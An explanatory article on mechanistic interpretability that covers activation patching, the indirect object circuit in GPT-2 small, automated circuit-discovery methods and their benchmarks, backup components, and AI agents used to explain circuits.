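# Locating model components and identifying the capabilities they represent

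## What is the difference between locating a component and knowing what it represents?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by examining, and often altering, their internal parts. A neural network is a program that runs on a large set of numbers, billions of them in a modern language model. Because an automated training process sets these numbers, engineers don't know in advance what any one part of the finished network does. Researchers therefore ask which parts a given behaviour depends on (location), and what information those parts carry and what abilities they support (content).

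An experiment can show that a component is important without showing what it represents, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, removing a radio's fuse stops the music, but only because it cuts the power.

### From a prompt to an answer

Most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer given the prompt "13 + 25 =" computes the next piece of text as follows.

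1. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Here "13" is one token and "25" another.
2. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, usually thousands long) for each token. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position.
3. In each layer, several *attention heads* move information between positions. A head working at the "=" sign computes a weight for each position up to that point, takes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at "=". In this way information about 13 and 25 can reach the place where the answer has to appear.
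4. An *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of values, its *neurons*, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, shrinks the list back to the original length and adds the result to the residual stream.
5. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary. If "38" has the highest score, "38" is the likeliest next token.

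Attention and MLP alternate through all the layers, often several dozen. Since every head and every MLP layer adds its output to the same running vector, the final vector is, apart from some rescaling, a plain sum:

final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this view central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of separate components. They also describe the usual division of labour, in which heads mostly route and combine information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts. This division is only a tendency, and accounts differ in the case of arithmetic, as discussed later.

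A model's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that training sets, and they are the same for every prompt. *Activations* are the values that the model's components compute while it processes a prompt, so they change with the prompt. This distinction limits what it can mean to say that a model "contains" the number 38. When the model processes "13 + 25 =", some activation may represent 38, while the parameters, if they hold anything relevant, hold a way of computing it.

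A model's *behaviour* is what it outputs on a given set of inputs, whereas a *capability* is something it can do across varied prompts and conditions, even if it doesn't always do it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when, roughly, it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The condition is meant to separate competence from performance. A badly worded prompt can make a model fail at a sum it can do, and a better prompt raises its score without giving it any new ability.

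### Features, and why neurons are poor units of meaning

A neuron would be easy to label if it were active whenever the text mentioned an even number and at no other time. Some neurons come close to this, but many respond strongly to several things that have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*.

For this reason, many researchers look instead for *features*, which are directions in activation space that represent recognisable properties. Each direction is a particular mixture of many values, so a feature can spread over hundreds of neurons, and one neuron can take part in hundreds of features. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that models encode more features than their activations have dimensions. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,000 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly at right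 angles. A model can therefore encode many more features if they interfere with one another slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section describes, are meant to separate these features.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons. Not every property is represented by a single direction either, as the arithmetic below illustrates. Whatever causes polysemantic neurons, a researcher who silences one may disturb several features at once, and then cannot tell from the changed output which of them mattered.

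### Four claims about one sum

Imagine a model that completes "13 + 25 =" with "38", and a team of researchers who have become interested in the MLP layer at layer 15. They might make any of these claims:

1. Altering the output of MLP 15 changes the model's answer.
2. The sum, 38, is decodable from the activations just after MLP 15.
3. The model uses that 38 to produce its answer.
4. The model can add two-digit numbers, and MLP 15 contributes to that capability.

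Papers and news reports slide from one to another without much friction. Each needs its own evidence.

**Altering the component.** The team might intervene on MLP 15 by ablating it, which means removing its contribution, or by activation patching, which means swapping in its activation from a run on another prompt. They would do the same to other components for comparison. If they set the output of MLP 15 to zero and the model now answers 37, the answer depends on MLP 15, at least under this kind of alteration.

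It is still unclear what MLP 15 carries. It might carry the sum, or only the fact that the answer is even, while other components supply its rough size. It might signal that the task is addition rather than subtraction. Or it might carry nothing specific to the task, and the zeros simply gave the later layers an input unlike any they met in training. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes a real model in which different components do supply different parts of the answer. Its MLP layers mainly approximate the answer's size, while its attention layers mainly work out whether the answer is odd or even and what remains after dividing it by 5 or 10. For 13 + 25, "somewhere near 38" and "ends in 8" together determine the answer. Removing either piece can make the answer wrong, even though neither piece alone represents the number 38.

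To show that the sum is decodable, the team needs a *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. They would fit it on many sums, test it on sums left out of training, and run a control to check that it doesn't succeed merely because it is flexible. They would not intervene on the model, which is one reason why either this claim or the previous one can be true without the other.

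*Assign and Add* (2026) is a good example of the method. It studies a small model that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock). Probes could not predict the model's output from activations before the layer 2 MLP, but they could from activations after it, so the paper concludes that this MLP is critical to the computation. That inference is fairly safe because layer 2 is the model's last, and little remains between the MLP and the output. If thirty more layers followed, the same contrast would show only where probes become able to predict the output.

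Whether information is readable also depends on the decoder. Suppose the activations after MLP 15 hold 13 and 25, each along its own direction. A linear probe can then return 38 by adding the two values itself, even if the model has not yet added them. A probe can also miss information that is present, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines use the word "representation", gives the example of the retina. Retinal signals contain the identity of the object in view, but no simple decoder can extract it until the brain has processed them further.

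An activation can contain information that has no effect on the rest of the model. In a hypothetical model that adds numbers, for example, the sum might be readable at a position that no later attention head uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count.

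To show that the model uses the sum, the team has to change only the part of the activation that encodes it and predict the result. If they replace the part that encodes 38 with the corresponding part from a run on "21 + 31 =", the model should now answer 52. This test is much more demanding than damaging a component and checking whether the answer is wrong, because damage could produce many different wrong answers and this test requires 52 specifically. A null result would be less informative, because if removing the sum left the answer at 38, the model might have a second copy elsewhere.

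Real models have passed tests of this kind. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models encode a number *a* as a point on a generalised helix. One coordinate grows with *a*. The others are the pairs cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair works like a dial that completes a turn every T numbers. On the dial for T = 10, 13 is at position 3 and 25 is at position 5. Moving 5 positions on from 3 gives 8, the last digit of 13 + 25 = 38.

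A helix that fits the activations well shows only that numbers can be decoded in this form. To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on sums with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix point for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they pasted in the full activation for the right number. The helix point's nine coordinates therefore carried most of what the model needed from an activation thousands of numbers long. Removing just those dimensions hurt performance about as much as removing the entire activation.

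Philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, lists this as one of three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The other two are that the pattern carries information about the property and that the system uses that information for its task. The possibility of error matters because it lets a representation explain failures as well as successes. If the invented model answered 48 instead of 38, and the team found that the activation after MLP 15 also stood for 48 and that overwriting it with 38 corrected the answer, they would have explained the mistake. Baker and colleagues note that many computer scientists call any informative internal state a representation. They think the stricter senses serve different projects but are not more correct. If a paper has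 evidence only for the loose sense, it cannot support conclusions that need the strict one.

Even if researchers show that a model uses an internal 38 to answer "13 + 25 =", the model may still be unable to add. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, and may well hold and use an internal 57, but it copied the number from the prompt. The model that answers 13 + 25 could have memorised that sum, or it could be using a method that works only when no digit carries over and so fails on 17 + 25.

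The evidence for a capability therefore has to come from many sums, worded in many ways. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes six phrasings of each arithmetic problem for this reason. Its sample prompt is "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" Of the four models tested, Llama-3.1 8B got 96% of the additions right, Gemma-2 2B 65%, Qwen-2.5 0.5B 37% and GPT-2 Small none. Gemma or Qwen might get 13 + 25 right, but it would be a stretch to say without qualification that either can add.

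Showing that MLP 15 *contributes* to addition takes still more work. The team would have to ablate it across the same range of sums, see accuracy fall, and then test the model on unrelated tasks. If ablating MLP 15 also ruined the model's spelling and French, it would contribute to addition only by supporting the model's general functioning.

### What "this component represents a capability" can mean

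An activation can represent a property or a quantity, such as 13, 38, or "the answer is even". The ability to add is neither of these and belongs to the whole model, so components do not literally represent capabilities. Harding and Sharadin attribute capabilities to the complete function from input tokens to logits. A single MLP layer only maps one vector to another, so it does not take in a question or produce an answer.

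Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J adds two numbers in stages. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carries the numbers to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn the sum into logits. It would be odd to attribute the ability to add to just one of these stages. The 2024 work on Fourier features also describes different stages, with attention layers doing most of the modular addition, so "MLP layers do the adding" would not hold as a general rule.

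The phrase can still be useful shorthand if someone could spell out what it means. For the invented model, the full claim might be that on two-digit additions in these six wordings, the output of MLP 15 carries the sum, later layers use it to set the answer, and ablating MLP 15 lowers the model's accuracy at addition while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. Every part of that claim is testable, and a study may well establish some parts without testing others. The claim should include the range of prompts because, as Barez and colleagues observe, research on circuits (subsets of components that reproduce most of a model's behaviour on one task) usually defines a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it. A circuit for "addition" is then a circuit for those queries, and whether it also handles three-digit numbers or word problems is a separate question.

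Internal evidence can still be relevant to capabilities. Harding and Sharadin allow that a test of a capability may include conditions on a model's internal states, such as a requirement that the model track certain properties of the input. Correct answers alone don't always distinguish a model that adds from one that has seen the sums before. If patching in a different first number changes the answer by the right amount, across sums the model is unlikely to have memorised, the case that it adds is much stronger.

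## How do researchers find the components behind a behaviour?

Most searches for the components behind a behaviour use activation patching, which swaps activations between two prompts, as described for MLP 15 in the previous section. The method needs two prompts that differ in one respect and a number that measures the behaviour.

Since 2022 the standard practice task has been *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary" (the indirect object) and not "John" (the subject). Researchers usually measure this with the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model gives "Mary" the higher probability.

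### Activation patching, step by step

The numbers here are invented, but the procedure is the usual one.

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the original prompt, and the researchers save every component's activations. The logit difference is 3.5.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes a version that ends "Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the logit difference, still Mary minus John, is −3.5.
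3. **Patched run.** The model processes one of the two prompts again, but the researchers overwrite one component's activation with the saved one from the other run. Later layers compute as usual from there.

They then repeat the third step for each component they want to test.

The "corrupted" prompt is an ordinary sentence, and the choice of sentence determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching picks out components that deal with the landmark. If it is an Italian translation of the first, patching picks out components that track the language. Components that handle something common to both prompts don't show up. Setting activations to zero is much less selective, because it flags a component that matters for any reason.

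Researchers can patch in either direction. In *noising*, they put a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1, the model needed the clean activation to maintain its answer, so noising tests necessity. In *denoising*, they put a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the logit difference rises from −3.5 to 3, that one activation was sufficient to restore the answer.

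Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising results don't imply each other. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if A and B both carry the right information. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of them, denoising either restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does nothing because B still carries the right information. A team that patches in only one direction will therefore miss A and B in one of these two cases.

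A component can also be sufficient to restore a behaviour without being the whole mechanism behind it. In another of their invented circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the two words together to produce "Prize". The head is part of the mechanism, but denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the information the head copied.

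*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also sets a stricter standard for calling components "necessary". It argues that a patching effect averaged over many prompts shows only that changing the patched components is enough to shift the output. Other components might shift it equally well, and the average doesn't establish that the model would have answered a particular prompt differently without the patched ones. The paper still recommends patching in both directions as a practical step.

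### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known application is a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 100,000 sentences like the Mary-and-John example. The right name received a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the mean difference between the two logits was 3.56. The researchers wanted to explain the whole process by which the model uses the names to produce the answer, and they found a circuit of 26 heads.

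Researchers can trace a behaviour backwards from the model's output using *path patching*, which changes only what one component sends to a chosen later component. Ordinary patching of an attention head changes everything downstream of it, so it doesn't show whether the head acts on the logits directly or through another head. With path patching, researchers first find the heads that write directly to the logits, then the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

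Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the last group copies the remaining name to the output.

| Role | What the heads do in the example | Main evidence for the role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" | They attend mostly to the preceding token |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition | On random tokens, they attend to earlier copies of the current token |
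| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition by attending from the second "John" to "went" | They show the expected attention and copying on repeated random sequences |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Carry the repetition signal to the final position and steer the name movers away from "John" | Patching them moves the name movers' attention back towards the first "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output | They copy names in over 95% of tests, against under 20% for an average head |
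| Negative name mover heads (2) | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | They pass the same copying test with the sign reversed |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Take over when the name movers are missing | They gain a strong effect on the logits once the name movers are gone |

The researchers tested the circuit on its own by replacing the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is giving to whom but keeps the grammar. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

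However, the 26 heads need MLP layers to do the task. The researchers left all the MLP layers running, and the model failed when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

The circuit also failed the hardest of their tests, which was for *completeness*, or whether the circuit includes everything relevant. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. Both should deteriorate in the same way if the circuit is complete. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but an automated search for bad cases found selections that produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the original logit difference.

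### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of patching by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides such work into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, then decide how finely to divide the model, and finally patch repeatedly to remove the parts the behaviour doesn't need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step.

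ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose *edges* are the connections between them. Because each component reads the sum of everything that earlier components wrote to the residual stream, every earlier component has an edge to every later one. This gives GPT-2 small about 32,000 edges. To remove an edge, the algorithm replaces the earlier component's contribution to the later component's input with its contribution from the corrupted prompt.

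ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, it removes incoming edges one at a time and measures how much further the output probabilities move from the full model's, using KL divergence. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out. Otherwise, it puts the edge back. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

For a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But Conmy and colleagues report that results depend heavily on the metric and the corrupted data. On two tiny models built to run known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

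ACDC has to test every edge separately, which is too slow for large models. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which give the rate at which the metric changes as an activation changes:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the metric

Researchers then keep the edges with the highest scores. The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the clean and corrupted activations, which can be badly wrong. Say an activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the metric rises one-for-one with the activation up to 1 and is flat after that. Patching would lower the metric by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP would score the edge as irrelevant.

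The *integrated-gradients* version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. With points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the gradient is 1 at the lowest point and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying this by the distance of 3 gives an estimated effect of 0.6, which is still too small, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. One variant takes its intermediate points between the two inputs, and another between the two sets of activations.

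*Edge pruning* learns which edges to keep. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge a mask *z* between 0 and 1. The component at the receiving end gets

*z* × clean contribution + (1 − *z*) × corrupted contribution

summed over its incoming edges. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the masks, to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing most masks towards 0. At the end the masks round to 0 or 1. All the masks change together, so the method can take account of edges that matter only in combination, which ACDC and EAP largely ignore.

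On a varied version of the indirect object task, edge pruning found a circuit as faithful as the next-best method's, with 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, on a task of evaluating logical expressions. They looked for one circuit using prompts with instructions and another using prompts with worked examples. Each circuit matched the full model's performance with about 1,550 of the model's 3.88 million edges, or 0.04%. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

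### Measuring faithfulness

Whichever method proposes a circuit, someone has to check how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues use this formula for *faithfulness* in their benchmark:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the metric, usually a logit difference, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4, the empty circuit −1 and the proposed circuit 3. Then f = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of what the components contribute. The 87% for the indirect object circuit is a simpler ratio, 3.10/3.56, which would equal f only if the empty circuit scored zero.

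Faithfulness can exceed 1. If a circuit omits components that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers, it might score 5 where the full model scores 4, giving f = 6/5 = 1.2. This circuit contains the parts that help with the task but doesn't accurately describe what the model does, so whether the result is good depends on the purpose.

Mueller and colleagues therefore use two metrics. They build circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and plot f against size. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. If f were 1.2 at every size, the CPR would be 1.2 and the CMD 0.2, while if f were 0.8 at every size, the CPR would be 0.8 and the CMD would still be 0.2.

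The faithfulness score also depends on which edges the evaluation keeps. Some evaluations restore every outgoing edge of the components where the selected edges start, including edges the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A faithfulness score means little unless the study reports which method it used.

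### How well the automated methods do

The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods on the same data. Its tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions from the Easy and Challenge sets of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues skipped some combinations of model and task, for instance where a model split numbers into separate digits. A separate track, covered later, tests whether methods can find a particular variable inside an activation.

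Llama was the only model they tested on every task. Its CMD scores, where lower is better, were:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (between inputs) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
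| EAP-IG (between activations) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

On the two well-studied tasks, edge attribution is close to perfect by this measure. It is clearly weaker on ARC Challenge, at 0.18 to 0.37, though still far better than random. Scoring whole components barely beats random there, probably because each component kept adds all of its edges to the circuit, which quickly uses up the size limit.

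It's unclear why ARC Challenge is harder. Llama may use a larger share of its components to answer science questions, so that no small circuit would be enough, or the methods may choose worse edges when prompts are longer and more varied. Scores depend on the model too, as on ARC Easy, where the second version of EAP-IG scored 0.04 on Gemma and 0.30 on Llama. The only ARC Challenge results are for Llama.

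Surprisingly, patching every edge exactly was not always better than estimating the effects. Exact patching scored 0.02 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen, where EAP-IG scored 0.01 or 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

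A low CMD shows that a circuit behaves like the model, but the circuit may not contain the right edges. To test whether methods find the right edges, the benchmark includes a small model trained to use a known circuit. A method's score on this model is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. The best method, EAP-IG between activations, scored 0.81, and the random baseline scored 0.44.

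*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. One team combined the scores of several existing methods. Another discarded edges that were estimated to help on some samples of the data and hurt on others. A third scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges.

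The gains were uneven. On GPT-2's indirect object task, the best combination raised CPR from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43, while its CMD stayed at 0.03. Both CPR values are well above 1 because many of these circuits favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The team that filtered out unstable edges equalled or beat the best existing CMD in four of its nine combinations of model and task, and came within 0.03 of it in four more. In the ninth, multiple choice in Llama, its CMD was 0.45, against 0.09 for plain EAP. Path scoring had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 and 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. Nobody submitted an entry for ARC Challenge.

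### Backup components

Wang and colleagues removed all at once the GPT-2 heads that write the answer, called name movers. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying "Mary" instead. They suggest that GPT-2 may have learned to cope with missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

A backup makes an important component look unimportant, since noising measures only the loss that remains after the backup compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. The original component still showed 30% of its true effect, but it could easily rank below less important components that have no backup.

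*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a puzzle from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown, so by a simple with-and-without test her throw made no difference. The usual solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. Under that condition, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw.

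Researchers can noise one group of components while holding later ones at their clean values, so that the later ones cannot compensate. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, this reversed the ranking of the primary and backup name movers. Under ordinary noising, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the primaries 0.14. With later components held fixed, the primaries had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

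Researchers rarely know in advance which components to pin, and there are too many combinations to try them all. The October 2026 paper therefore introduces JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of attention heads to test. Each head has a trainable score. At every step, the method draws sets of heads, favouring heads with high scores. It adds noise to all the heads in each set at once and can pin a random selection of later heads. It then raises the scores of heads that increase the damage when included. The sets start large, which exposes primaries and backups together, and shrink during training.

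Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in three models. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much of the behaviour disappears when they noise the circuit, and how specific that damage is to the task. Noising heads that many tasks rely on does a lot of damage, but the damage isn't specific to any one task. With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 for damage, 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.48 for specificity. Exact noising of one head at a time scored 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47. Choosing the best configuration separately for each task and measure raised JuntaLearner's scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but this comparison favours JuntaLearner because single-head noising has no such settings to choose.

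The choice of how to rank heads was much simpler but had a larger effect. Single-head noising scored 0.64 for damage when the researchers ranked heads by how much they helped the answer, and 0.56 when they ranked the same heads by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful.

Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On the third model, Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more specific but less faithful and less damaging to remove. Starting with large sets helped more consistently than pinning did. JuntaLearner's practical advantage is speed on larger models. On Llama-3.1 8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact noising took 97.

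### From a located component to its role

These search methods don't show what a component does. To work out the roles in their table, Wang and colleagues formed hypotheses about heads and tested them, often on inputs unlike the original sentences. For instance, they saw that the name movers raise the logit of "Mary" in proportion to how strongly they attend to it, and guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. They tested this by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time.

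The researchers also tested what information passes between heads. The duplicate token and induction heads might pass later heads either the identity of the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. When the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell almost as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. It barely changed when they changed the repeated name but kept its position. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mainly pass on position.

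Induction heads were already known to help models continue repeated sequences. The ones in this circuit have the usual attention pattern, but their output serves as a pointer, so a researcher who labelled them from earlier work would have got their function wrong.

If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting a name that occurs twice, as this account holds, repeating the other name should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

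This kind of work takes a lot of expert time, so several groups have tried to automate it with AI systems. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain a circuit that had already been located. Their June 2026 system, HyVE, has the language model examine one component at a time. The model writes code to observe the component, proposes a role for it, designs an intervention to test that proposal and revises the proposal if the test fails.

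One study tested an agent on 84 small transformers trained to follow simple programs, so that its answers could be compared with known ones. For each of the 163 components, the agent had to choose one of five labels and describe the component's role in words. It also had to work out what each whole circuit computes.

| Language model | Labels correct | Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | Circuit's task correctly described |
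| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components share one label, so an agent that always guessed it would be right 44% of the time. Describing the components is a harder test. The three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but more often made mistakes when testing those roles. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error.

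Khan and colleagues then used ten components from a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, that a previous study had linked to adding three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small models, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer when the answer could merely be read from the component's output, confusing decodable information with information the model uses, as described in the previous section.

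Famous circuits make poor tests for such agents because a model may recall published findings about them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect object circuit from published work, including the numbers of particular heads. The answer wrongly credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also states that the S-inhibition heads suppress John's logit directly, when they redirect the name movers' attention. Even on unfamiliar circuits, an agent can reach a correct description without running an experiment. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their small circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the tasks as accurately as HyVE did, but intervened on the model in only 15 cases.

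*S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, September 2026) argues that a component's role is evidence of whether it matters, and introduces a method that locates components and assigns their roles at the same time. The method uses only two roles. *Passthrough* components move information with little change, and *functional* components transform it. To tell them apart, the method measures how similar each pair of tokens is before and after the component. If tokens that were similar stay similar, the component counts as passthrough. Training alternates between choosing components and classifying them.

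Zheng and colleagues scored each circuit by how much accuracy the model lost when they masked it. On a task where GPT-2 predicts the last letter of an acronym, masking S³martCirc's circuit removed 97.5% of accuracy, while masking activation patching's removed 54.7%. When S³martCirc found all the components before classifying any, masking the resulting circuit removed only 4.3%, so alternating between finding and classifying helped. On the same task in Qwen3-1.7B, masking either method's circuit removed all of the model's accuracy, but S³martCirc's had 12 components and activation patching's had 32. These scores don't measure whether the model could still do other tasks, so some of the masked components may have been ones it also needs for those.

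The method's circuit for the acronym task included four of the eight heads that researchers had earlier identified by hand. Its labels for two of these heads matched the manual account. The other two can each play either of two roles depending on the intervention, but the method gave each a single label. Zheng and colleagues interpret that label as a sign of which role dominates.

The labels "functional" and "passthrough" also leave out most of what a manual analysis provides. Zheng and colleagues classed the name movers as functional because they amplify particular names in the output, whereas Wang and colleagues found that these heads copy names. A reader could not tell from either label that a head deals with names.

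## Is there only one circuit for a behaviour?

Each search method in the previous section produces one set of components and edges, which researchers usually call "the circuit" for the task. This name implies that another equally good search would find roughly the same set. Two 2026 studies, both co-authored by Jingcheng Niu, tested this assumption, and each found many different circuits for a single task. One concludes that the model has many mechanisms for the task, while the other concludes that it has one mechanism that many circuits can describe.

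Both studies compare circuits by their *overlap*, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, their overlap is 50/150, or 33%.

### A search that avoids earlier circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tried to find circuits in GPT-2 small that do the same task with as few edges in common as possible. They used DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges to keep, much as edge pruning does. It sets excluded edges to zero, so a circuit can't rely on information left over in the rest of the model. DiscoGP favours circuits that do the task, have few edges and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing edges:

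overlap penalty = (sum, over the edges of earlier circuits, of the probability of keeping each one) / (number of edges in the model)

On the indirect object task, searches with the penalty found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, out of about 32,500 in the model. Both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. On tests of English grammar and Python documentation, searches with the penalty found pairs of accurate circuits that overlapped by 5% to 11%.

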